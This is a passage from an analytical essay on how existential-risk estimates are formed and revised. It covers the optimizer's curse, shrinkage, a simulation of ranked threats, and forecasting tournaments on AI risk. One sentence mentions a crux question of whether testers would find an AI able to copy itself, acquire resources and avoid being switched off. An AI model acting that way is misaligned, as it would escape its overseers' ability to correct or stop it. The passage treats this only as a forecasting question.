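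*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will first find a way to make it safe, at a time nobody can predict. Each month without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more probable, while finding one would make the probability fall sharply. A person's worry can then reasonably rise steadily for years. Updating all the way at once is right in other cases, such as when a person's doubts rested on one specific obstacle and she learns it doesn't exist.

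A steady trend in someone's belief may also mean that they have already moved too far. A reader of that post imagined a listener who hears one person after another say they believe a claim, but doesn't know their reasons. If they all rely on the same evidence and she treats each statement as independent, she will count that evidence many times. She should then move partway back toward her earlier belief, and extrapolating the trend would make her error worse.

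One of Lewis's readers defended part of the original complaint, arguing that slow updating is common and that people who update too slowly produce steady trends more often than others. The reader guessed at a likelihood ratio of 2 and admitted that the number was made up. With that ratio, if half of all forecasters updated too slowly, a steady trend would raise the probability that a particular forecaster does so from 50% to 67%. That seems a fair weight to give one trend, though it is far from proof.

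A better test needs many questions with known answers. If a forecaster's first estimates are accurate but her later ones are increasingly underconfident, she is probably updating too slowly. Being ahead of other people is much weaker evidence of skill. Lewis imagined ten events that each deserve a 90% probability. The consensus gives each of them 90%, and one forecaster gives each 99%. As the evidence comes in, the consensus will move toward her nine times out of ten, and she will look wise. But on a standard measure of forecasting error she does worse than the consensus, 0.196 against 0.180, because of the one event that doesn't happen.

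The same mistake can lead people to dismiss a risk. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of striking within ten years, and its chance of striking each year stays the same as long as it hasn't happened yet. After five years without the disaster, the chance that it will strike in the remaining five is about 5%. The probability has fallen every year, as the forecaster could have predicted it probably would. If she extrapolates that trend and lowers her estimate to zero, she will ignore the remaining 5% risk.

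## Does picking out the worst-looking risks inflate their estimates?

People usually ask for the probability of risks at the top of somebody's list, and a risk can reach the top because it is very dangerous or because somebody overestimated it. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the top estimate tends to be too high even when the estimator has no tendency to exaggerate.

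Suppose two risks each have a true probability of 1%, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to come out at 0.5% or 1.5%. Either estimate taken alone is right on average. But at least one of them will be 1.5% in three cases out of four, so the higher of the two averages

0.75 × 1.5% + 0.25 × 0.5% = 1.25%

An analyst who always reports the higher estimate will therefore overestimate the risk by a quarter on average. With ten such risks, the highest estimate is almost always 1.5%.

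In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are normally distributed around zero. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the excess grows to 1.54. Equal options are the worst case, because only the errors determine the ranking. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, and when they are three apart, it is 0.07. These last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of their published numbers, which were too low.

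Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a two-line proof. Write *V* for an estimate and *μ* for the true value, with *i* the top-ranked option and *j* the one that really is highest. Then

*Vᵢ* − *μᵢ* ≥ *Vⱼ* − *μⱼ*

because *Vᵢ* is at least as large as *Vⱼ*, while *μᵢ* is no larger than *μⱼ*. The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

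The effect is weaker when the errors are shared. If the analyst overestimates or underestimates both risks by the same amount, choosing the higher estimate adds no bias. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that a naive estimate of the chosen option will be too optimistic or, for risks, too alarming, but this doesn't mean the choice was bad.

### Shrinkage

The remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and move it toward the average of its class, further the noisier it is. This is called shrinkage. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

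adjusted estimate = class average + *w* × (estimate − class average)

*w* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about Smith and Winkler's paper, made up a game that shows how this works. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. One box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each of these estimates is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Should you take the box labelled 60?

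The nine labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so real differences between the boxes can account for only about 5 of the 71.5, and *w* is about 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 therefore shrinks to about 49 coins, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice. The reader had actually put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes.

Shrinkage worked here because the player knew how large the errors were and had nine similar boxes to compare. Companies that run many experiments on their websites are in a similar position. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that estimates for the changes these companies choose to launch are often inflated, and they propose a shrinkage correction. But nobody has a record of true values for existential risks. Ben-Haim raises this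 difficulty about the Bayesian remedy in general, asking where the analyst would get the distributions.

### A simulation of a hundred threats

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (11 June 2026), titotal tried to work out how large the effect might be for existential risks by simulating a researcher who estimates the probability that each of 100 threats causes human extinction, then ranks the threats.

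Each threat first gets a true probability from a power law with an exponent of 2 and a floor of 1 in 10 million. With *u* for a random number between 0 and 1,

true probability = 10⁻⁷ / *u*

About 90% of threats then have a true probability below 1 in a million, and 99% are below 1 in 100,000. titotal chose a power law because the sizes of earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one, usually with an exponent between 2 and 3.

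The researcher then makes an error, which multiplies or divides the true probability by some factor:

estimate = true probability × 10^*e*

Here *e*, the error in orders of magnitude, follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so about 68% of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. titotal based this spread on how widely experts disagree in surveys, and capped estimates at 100%.

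titotal repeated this several thousand times. The median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold. In one run the researcher gave the top threat 6.64%, and its true probability was 0.00002%.

titotal then changed the assumptions to see which ones mattered.

| Change to the simulation | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | About 60,000-fold |
| 10 threats | About 1,000-fold |
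| 1,000 threats | About 1,000,000-fold |
| Errors of one order of magnitude | Roughly 100 times smaller |
| Errors of three orders of magnitude | Roughly 100 times larger |
| Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | Still at least about tenfold |
| Exponent 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | Over 100-fold |

Raising the exponent to 4 made little difference, because the errors already largely determined the ranking. The overestimate disappeared only when titotal combined few threats, small errors, widely spread true risks and a strong bias against predicting doom. The opposite extremes gave a trillionfold overestimate.

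In another version, 50 of the threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 were "speculative", with errors of two. Both groups' true probabilities came from the same power law. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one, because the ranking was better at finding the truly worse threats when errors were smaller.

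titotal compared this with the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where the existential risk from AI is 100 times the risk from nuclear war. If Ord also thought that his AI estimate was much more uncertain, titotal argued, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the bigger risk. titotal did not claim that he should, because that depends on how uncertain Ord considers each estimate.

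### The base rate inside the simulation

The power law for true risks is a base rate that nobody has measured, and it has a large effect on the simulation's results. Each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability of 1% or more, so the chance that any of the 100 threats does is about 1 in 1,000. Before the imaginary researcher has looked at any threat, the simulation has all but ruled out that one of them deserves an estimate of 1%. This supports one reader's objection that the simulation excludes genuinely probable threats by assumption.

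titotal called the power law "a little dodgy" and the likeliest place for the argument to go wrong. The evidence for it compares small earthquakes with large earthquakes. The simulation needs a distribution across different kinds of danger, such as earthquakes, pandemics and AI, and the one does not tell us the other. titotal's defence was that a power law has a longer tail than most alternatives, which makes the curse milder, so a different shape would probably make things worse.

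The most popular criticism in the comments was that the parameters explain the whole result. The commenter pointed out that the true risks span about two orders of magnitude, while the errors span about eight. He argued that the true range should be much wider, since the most and least plausible existential risks surely differ by more than a factor of 100. titotal replied with the run in the last row of the table, where the true risks spanned seven orders of magnitude and the median overestimate was still over 100-fold. This is a good reply to the claim that the curse goes away, but the run also supports much of the criticism, because two modest changes reduced the result by a factor of several hundred.

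titotal argues that raising the floor wouldn't change the size of the overestimate, which is true as long as the estimates stay below 100%. But a floor 100 times higher would usually push the top estimate past 100%. So if the errors are as large as titotal assumed, and published estimates for the top threats are single-digit or low double-digit percentages, the true risks must be very low. Most of the argument therefore depends on the size of the errors.

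Disagreement among experts is an imperfect guide to the size of the error. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. If those experts' estimates followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation would be about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and by titotal's rule of thumb the overestimate would be around 2,000-fold instead of 60,000-fold. Combining estimates can reduce the error further. Averaging 16 independent estimates on the logarithmic scale cuts the error to a quarter of that of a single estimate, so an error of two orders of magnitude would fall to half an order of magnitude.

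But experts aren't independent, and errors they share don't average out. Shared errors don't show up as disagreement either, so the true errors could be larger than the spread of estimates. titotal argued that even if discussion reduced a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high.

Another reader asked why we should shrink a new risk toward the average. He had a good reference class for a new health charity. Most health programmes aren't spectacularly effective, so a poorly studied one that appears to beat the best is probably overrated. He saw no comparable reason to expect a programme against existential risks to resemble a health programme. The same problem affects the 100 threats, because we have to choose a reference class before we can shrink an estimate toward the class average. An estimate for AI will shrink to different values depending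 on whether the class is "proposed extinction risks" or "technologies that could change everything".

### The median and the average

The 60,000 is a median over many simulated runs, so it is the wrong number to divide an estimate by, even if we accept all of titotal's assumptions. A credence in a catastrophe is the average of the probabilities that the catastrophe might have, weighted by how likely each is. When those probabilities span many orders of magnitude, the average can be far above the median.

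A version with bell curves makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the logarithms (to base 10) of the true probabilities are centred on −5, or 1 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors have a standard deviation of 2. A researcher estimates that a threat has a 1% probability, which is −2 on this scale. The weight is

*w* = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

so the centre of the adjusted distribution is

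−5 + 0.2 × (−2 − (−5)) = −4.4

This makes the median 10^(−4.4), or about 0.004%. The remaining variance is 1 × 4/5 = 0.8. For a distribution of this shape, the average is found by adding half of the variance times ln 10 to the exponent:

10^(−4.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.303) ≈ 10^(−3.48) ≈ 0.033%

So the average is about eight times the median. The researcher's 1% is 250 times the median but only 30 times the average, which is the credence she ought to have. There is only about a 6% chance that the true probability is above 0.1%, but that possibility accounts for more than two-thirds of the average.

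The difference can change a decision. The $50 million safety measure in the earlier example was worth funding at any probability above 0.005%. The average, which is the right figure for this purpose, is above that threshold, but a government that used the median would reject the measure.

The same holds under titotal's own power law. If the estimate is 1%, Bayes' rule gives a median true probability of about 0.00003% and an average of about 0.0012%. The credence, which is the average, is therefore corrected roughly 850-fold, and the median roughly 29,000-fold. An 850-fold correction is still enormous, and titotal's general point holds if the assumptions are correct.

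But they matter a great deal. In the next table, the estimate stays at 1% and the errors stay at two orders of magnitude. Only the centre of the true risks changes.

| Typical true risk in the class | Median after shrinkage | Average after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.025% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.1% |

In the last row, the average is slightly above the original estimate, so the researcher has nothing to correct. Someone who thinks that threats on such lists typically carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 can accept the optimizer's curse, and that the estimates are typically off by a factor of 100, and still keep the 1% estimate. Nobody has the data to tell which row is right.

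The reversal between grounded and speculative threats also appears in the averages, but it is smaller than in the medians. In the first row's class, for example, a speculative threat is estimated at 1% and a grounded one at 0.1%, and the grounded estimate has an error of only half an order of magnitude. After shrinkage, the grounded threat has a median of 0.04% and an average of about 0.07%. It is ten times as dangerous as the speculative threat by the medians, but only twice as dangerous by the averages.

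This is also when the curse should affect what people work on. One of titotal's readers noted that if all estimates are equally noisy, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though that estimate is far too high. Shrinkage changes the order only when some estimates are noisier than others. A second reader added that a noisy estimate can be a reason to study a threat, because research that settles whether it is serious would be very valuable.

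### What coming first tells us

Some people are suspicious when a statistical argument cuts an estimate by orders of magnitude even though nobody has learned anything new about the threat. titotal answers that a risk's ranking first among many uncertain estimates is itself information. Similarly, the winner of an auction has usually valued the item more highly than everyone else did, so experienced bidders offer less than they think it is worth.

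The answer is right for someone who knows only that a threat came first. But if we know the threat's estimate, the typical size of its error and the distribution of true risks, and the errors are independent, we learn nothing more about its risk from its rank or the number of other threats on the list. In the example above, a 1% estimate shrinks to 0.033% whether the researcher looked at 10 threats or 1,000. Examining more threats makes the top estimate higher, which is why the overestimate in the simulation grew, but it gives no reason to shrink a given estimate by more. The other threats' estimates do help us learn what the class is like, as the labels on the nine boxes did.

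The curse can apply even to a person who has only ever thought about one risk. It wouldn't, according to titotal, if she had chosen that risk at random. But people get asked for their probability of doom from AI rather than from supervolcanoes because others had already ranked AI near the top. If she holds the beliefs that led them to rank it there, she also shares their errors.

titotal uses a similar argument to explain why AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are near the top of most lists. In the simulation, each new run usually produces a different winner, so the agreement looks like evidence against it. titotal suggests that early writers on AI risk overestimated it and that their view spread through a closely connected community. One reader called this an extraordinary claim. He argued that researchers from quite separate backgrounds had come to worry about AI because of the arguments,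 often before anybody ranked anything, and that the simulation has no step in which evidence corrects an estimate.

titotal is certainly right that agreement among groups is weaker evidence when the groups read each other. But titotal offers little more than a story about how the belief could have spread, which doesn't show that it spread that way. To make progress, someone would have to trace which experts formed their view independently and what persuaded them.

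titotal also admits that there is no way to validate the simulation directly, and suggests giving a research group an analogous ranking task with known answers. The post ends more cautiously than its title. titotal thinks published estimates are probably too high, perhaps far too high, but says that the evidence doesn't justify a precise number, and that threats can be worth preventing even if they wouldn't kill everyone.

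### Correcting the same estimate twice

Before shrinking someone's estimate, we need to know whether they have already shrunk it. Smith and Winkler's theorem applies to raw estimates, which are right on average for a given true value. An estimate adjusted using Bayes' rule with a suitable prior is instead right on average for a given set of evidence, so selecting the highest of such estimates does not inflate them.

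The review teams from the earlier example show why. If one team examines 100 proposed risks with a base rate of 10%, nine sound and nine unsound mechanisms get through, and someone who started from that base rate will give each of the 18 a 50% chance of being sound. She picked out these 18 because they looked the worst of the hundred, and half of them are sound, as she estimated. A critic who multiplies her odds by 1 to 9 again, because only 10% of proposed risks are sound, counts the base rate twice and brings her estimate back down to 10%.

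The mistake can be much worse with the simulation's figures. A researcher who has properly reduced an estimate from 1% to 0.033% might publish only the reduced figure. A reader who mistakes it for a raw estimate and divides it by 60,000 will get about 1 in 180 million.

Estimates that have already been partly corrected are harder to deal with. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, divides its estimate of the benefits of treating children for worms by about 8, because the estimate depends heavily on a single trial. titotal looked for similar adjustments in estimates of existential risk and found none, but allows that a person whose first guess was 20% may have lowered it to 5% out of modesty, and doubts that she would have lowered it by the right amount. If the right answer was 2%, her first guess needed dividing by 10, but her 5% needs dividing by only 2.5. Someone who doesn't know about the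 first reduction and divides her 5% by 10 will arrive at 0.5%.

How a person arrived at an estimate usually gives some indication of whether she has already shrunk it. If she multiplied her guesses for the steps of a scenario without asking how often such scenarios turn out to be sound, she probably has not. If she started with the record of similar warnings and then asked how far the details of this case should move her, she has, though she may not have chosen a reasonable reference class. If she expects her estimate to fall on average as she learns more, then by conservation of expected evidence she has not finished correcting it.

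Many published figures come with no such account. A reader who doesn't know whether a 10% estimate is raw or already corrected can average over the two possibilities. If she thinks the estimate is equally likely to be already corrected or to need correcting to 0.1%, her credence should be about 5%. Dividing the estimate by a large factor would be justified only if she were nearly certain that the estimator had ignored the base rate.

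## What happened to the estimates when risks were studied further?

If the highest published estimates of existential risk are far too high, as the optimizer's curse suggests, careful study should lower most of them. We can check this because a few people and groups recorded their estimates before and after weeks or years of study. Nearly all of these estimates concern AI.

### Four months of paid argument

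The largest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and produced the 3% and 0.38% figures for extinction from AI mentioned earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the tournament brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate near-term forecasts. The 169 participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. The organisers could not score forecasts of extinction in time to reward accuracy, so they gave bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

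*The Extinction Tournament* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI (AI experts only) | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing clues by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong.

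But two people who follow Bayes' rule can also stay far apart if they started with different priors and already knew most of what the other side had to say. Karger and colleagues have some further evidence for their explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate suggests a bias, but the forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who expects the danger to arrive late would make the same ones.

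Participants also gave more ordinary reasons for the stalemate. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another complained that the teams had to divide their attention among dozens of questions when only a few disagreements mattered. He remembered one success, with a team-mate who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. After reading Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, the team-mate could imagine somebody solving that problem.

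The people who stayed to the end were not typical experts. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about existential risk for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The tournament's reading material on AI may also have kept participants' estimates from changing. It listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had taken Joe Carlsmith's calculation, the source of one well-known 5% estimate, and put in their own figures. Someone who does this has studied the risk, but their estimate isn't independent of Carlsmith's.

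A separate survey of the public is a reason to distrust the numbers. People who answered in percentages gave a median probability of extinction of 5%. When the question used odds and offered different examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect would be a factor of 750, far more than any change from the discussions.

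### Sceptics and worriers in one room

In April and May 2023 the organisers tried again with 22 people and one subject, the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes how they recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was very unlikely, and 11 experts who were seriously worried. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or an economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

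They read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

How much the estimates fell depends on how one averages them. The arithmetic mean of the two medians fell by a fifth, from 12.6% to 10.1%. The geometric mean fell only from 1.58% to 1.55%, because the sceptics' small rise almost cancelled the other group's fall in proportional terms.

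Eight weeks of work resolved very little uncertainty by either measure. On Augenblick and Rabin's scale, a credence of 25% has an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Squaring a move of five percentage points gives 0.0025, about 1.3% of that uncertainty. If moves of this size are typical of such projects, a coherent participant should expect a project to resolve about 1.3% of her uncertainty. Individual changes may have been larger than the change in the median, since changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

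Much of the change in estimates also had nothing to do with the other side's arguments. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited political and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three would probably have lowered their estimates without the project. Their reason concerns whether people will prevent a catastrophe and doesn't make the mechanism behind it less plausible.

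The organisers had hoped that the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen in the next few years, because then events would show who was right. They asked participants to find "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. For a typical worried participant, a good crux had roughly these numbers: she gives it a 20% chance of coming true, and her 25% would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average is still her present credence, as coherence requires:

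0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

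The two groups disagreed largely about the reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction improbable. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. These classes differ in the ways described earlier, so 80 hours of reading about AI would not necessarily help a forecaster choose between them. The groups also disagreed about how much to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

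Despite their very different headline estimates, the sceptics and the worried participants both thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically useful mental work by 2100 (the median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%). When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried participants 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant in 2045. A large part of the 200-fold gap for 2100 is therefore a disagreement about dates, and someone who takes the danger seriously can still give a low estimate for this century. Several sceptics said they found their own figures uncomfortably high.

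One of the sceptical experts later argued that the sceptics' refusal to raise their estimates is informative. The organisers had picked them for their low estimates, but many hours of study could still have exposed flaws in their reasoning and led them to go up by a few points. That's fair, and it applies equally to the worried group, who could also have discovered that their case was weak. But people picked for holding strong views on a much-discussed subject have usually heard the main objections already. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not.

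### The first questions with answers

The tournament also included shorter-range questions, and by 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
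|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything. Counted as one surprise, they are roughly 2 to 4 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which supports specifically the experts' view of how fast AI improves. If the results were independent, the ratio would be about 65.

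That should raise a superforecaster's estimate of extinction, but perhaps not by much. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.225%, rising to about 1% if very capable AI arrives by 2070. So even if they had been certain that it would arrive by then, their median would have been only about a third of the AI experts' figure.

Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 per kilogram by 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air were at least 30 times too high. Anyone who takes the AI results as evidence that experts see change coming would have to count these results as evidence against it.

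Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no detectable relation to how much risk a person saw by 2100. This was disappointing, since the tournament was partly meant to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. However, the score combines questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen, so we can't use it to tell whether the people who were right about AI were more worried than the rest.

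Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well largely because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so their success gives little support to base rates. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will be right until the first catastrophe, so we can't tell from its record whether the risk is 0.1% or 3%.

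### Newer forecasts

In 2025 the same organisation began surveying a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answers some questions more than once, so changes in its answers aren't caused by different people taking part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI would matter by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. On the scale they used, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and the maximum, 10, is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

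Here the gap between the two groups did narrow, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nobody had paid them to persuade each other, and nine months of news narrowed the gap more than the tournament's arguments had, at least on this question. But the scale measures impact, and a technology can be as important as electricity without threatening anyone's survival.

The panel's most recent figures on severe harm come from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI improves slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it improves rapidly. These figures can't be treated as later entries in the tournament's series of extinction estimates, because such a catastrophe could leave 7 billion people alive and because each figure assumes a particular rate of AI progress.

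Conditional forecasts are still useful for studying change, because they record in advance how news should affect an estimate. Suppose, to simplify, that an expert agrees with both medians, about 2% if AI progress is slow and about 10% if it is rapid, and thinks the two equally likely, with nothing in between. Her overall estimate today is 6%. By 2030 it should have moved to one of those two figures, even if nobody has examined her argument further. If many experts think as she does and AI improves rapidly, the published estimates will rise because of that progress, not because of closer scrutiny.

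### Carlsmith and Ord

When a single author explains a revision, it is easier to interpret than a change in a group's median. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after he had studied the question for a long report, and he suspected that the original figure had simply been wrong.

The author changed this estimate because he looked at the number again and decided it had never matched what he believed, not because of new events or other people's arguments. Such corrections could raise or lower an estimate, and we expect them to be common when people first produce a probability by guessing at each step of a scenario and multiplying.

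Later estimates have often started from Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He warned that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* called this surprisingly precise for the subject, and argued that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude may remain appropriate even after years of research. A reader suggested that the 3 may come from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which can be off by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2, so Ord may only have meant that he was confident of the order of magnitude.

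The tournament offers a rough check on that confidence.

| Risk | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Median superforecaster, extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |

Ord's category also includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, so his figures should be higher. That might explain a factor of a few, but for pandemics it would have to explain a factor of 330, which is hard to believe. For nuclear war, the tournament's experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone, more than five times Ord's figure for the wider category. Different people made these estimates, so they aren't revisions of Ord's. But if equally serious study can lead to answers this far apart, a factor of 3 is much too narrow a margin.

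The post raises two other problems with tracking Ord's estimates over time. First, it was unclear which dangers he counted under "unaligned" AI. He mostly discussed a system that seizes control, but also mentioned a gradual handover of power and deliberate misuse by people. A later figure for AI could therefore differ only because it covers more or fewer of these. Second, the writer admitted to moving "quite significantly" toward Ord's estimates just from learning them, because Ord was clearly very intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer. This was reasonable, but when many readers do it, the community's estimates will converge on Ord's judgement and look more stable than the evidence behind them.

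### Tracing an estimate back to its evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained case that estimates of existential risk shrink when the risks are studied further. In 2020 he took a post at Oxford that required him to spend half his time on longtermism, the view that benefiting people in the far future is among the most important things we can do. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, he said he did not think existential risk was "very high." He also said that he admired effective altruism's work on poverty and global health, but came to think that its turn to the far future had replaced well-supported projects with poorly supported ones.

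Thorstad is a useful counterexample to the idea that anybody who studies these arguments closely ends up worried. People who volunteer to study a risk are often worried already, but Thorstad studied it partly because his contract required him to.

In his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks", Thorstad examines the evidence for published risk estimates, starting with climate change and moving on to other dangers, including AI. He concludes that estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude, that the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim, and that there is a "regression to the inscrutable". By this he means that when a risk is easy to check, as with climate change, the evidence tends to support only a low figure, and concern then shifts to risks that are harder to check.

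One of his readers suggested that the numbers were high because people who know very little about a risk tend to give it a probability between 1% and 90%, even though their ignorance is just as compatible with one far below 1%. The public survey fits this well, since the answers fell by a factor of 750,000 when people no longer had to think in percentages.

But showing that an estimate rests on slim evidence undermines it without supplying a lower one. If the only argument for a 5% risk fails, we should return to the credence we had before we heard it. For climate change, we can base that credence on physics and on warm periods in the Earth's past. For AI, it depends on the reference class, which is what people disagreed about to begin with. Kemp and colleagues would add that climate researchers have rarely studied the worst outcomes, so evidence for those outcomes is lacking partly because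 few people have looked for it.

Very low replacement estimates are also hard to justify. The 0.00002% that Carlsmith attributed to Thorstad is 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's own 5%. Anyone who thinks there is a chance *s* that 5% is the right figure must have an overall credence of at least *s* × 5%, so a credence of 0.00002% requires *s* to be no more than 1 in 250,000. Few people have good enough reason to be that sure that a colleague's careful report is wrong.

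Thorstad could answer that he reached his number by doubting each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument. Six probabilities of just under 8% multiply to 0.00002%, and none of those doubts is extreme on its own. But this calculation is reliable only if he is confident of each percentage even on the assumption that all the earlier steps are true. If the first four steps turned out to be true despite those odds, he would have good reason to suspect that he had misjudged the whole subject, and the last two would look less improbable. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he has misjudged it so badly that the right answer is 5%, the total is 0.005%, which is 250 times his figure.

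A third reply is that a critic looking for exaggerated estimates will examine the ones that look exaggerated, just as someone looking for failed alarms will find them. The series can show that particular numbers are badly supported, but not what share of all estimates would shrink, because nobody chose its subjects at random and it includes no search for risks that people have underestimated.

Thorstad still takes small risks seriously. He has written that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening", and he credits effective altruists with being among the few who warned about pandemics before COVID-19. He disputes the estimates, and objects to spending that makes sense only if the risks are high.

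### Whether the estimates tend to fall

Among the people and groups who recorded a probability before and after further study, estimates did not generally fall. In the 2023 project, the worried group lowered its estimate by a fifth and the sceptics raised theirs by a fifth. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled, and the forum writer mentioned earlier went from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. Estimates among the tournament's 169 participants moved little in either direction.

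The four changes don't show that estimates tend to rise, either. All of them concern AI and happened while AI systems were improving faster than most forecasters expected. The same news could have affected several of them, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The lower figures in this section mostly came from different people. Superforecasters' estimates were lower than experts', and Thorstad's was lower than Carlsmith's. A disagreement between two people is easily mistaken for a fall if the lower estimate appears second.

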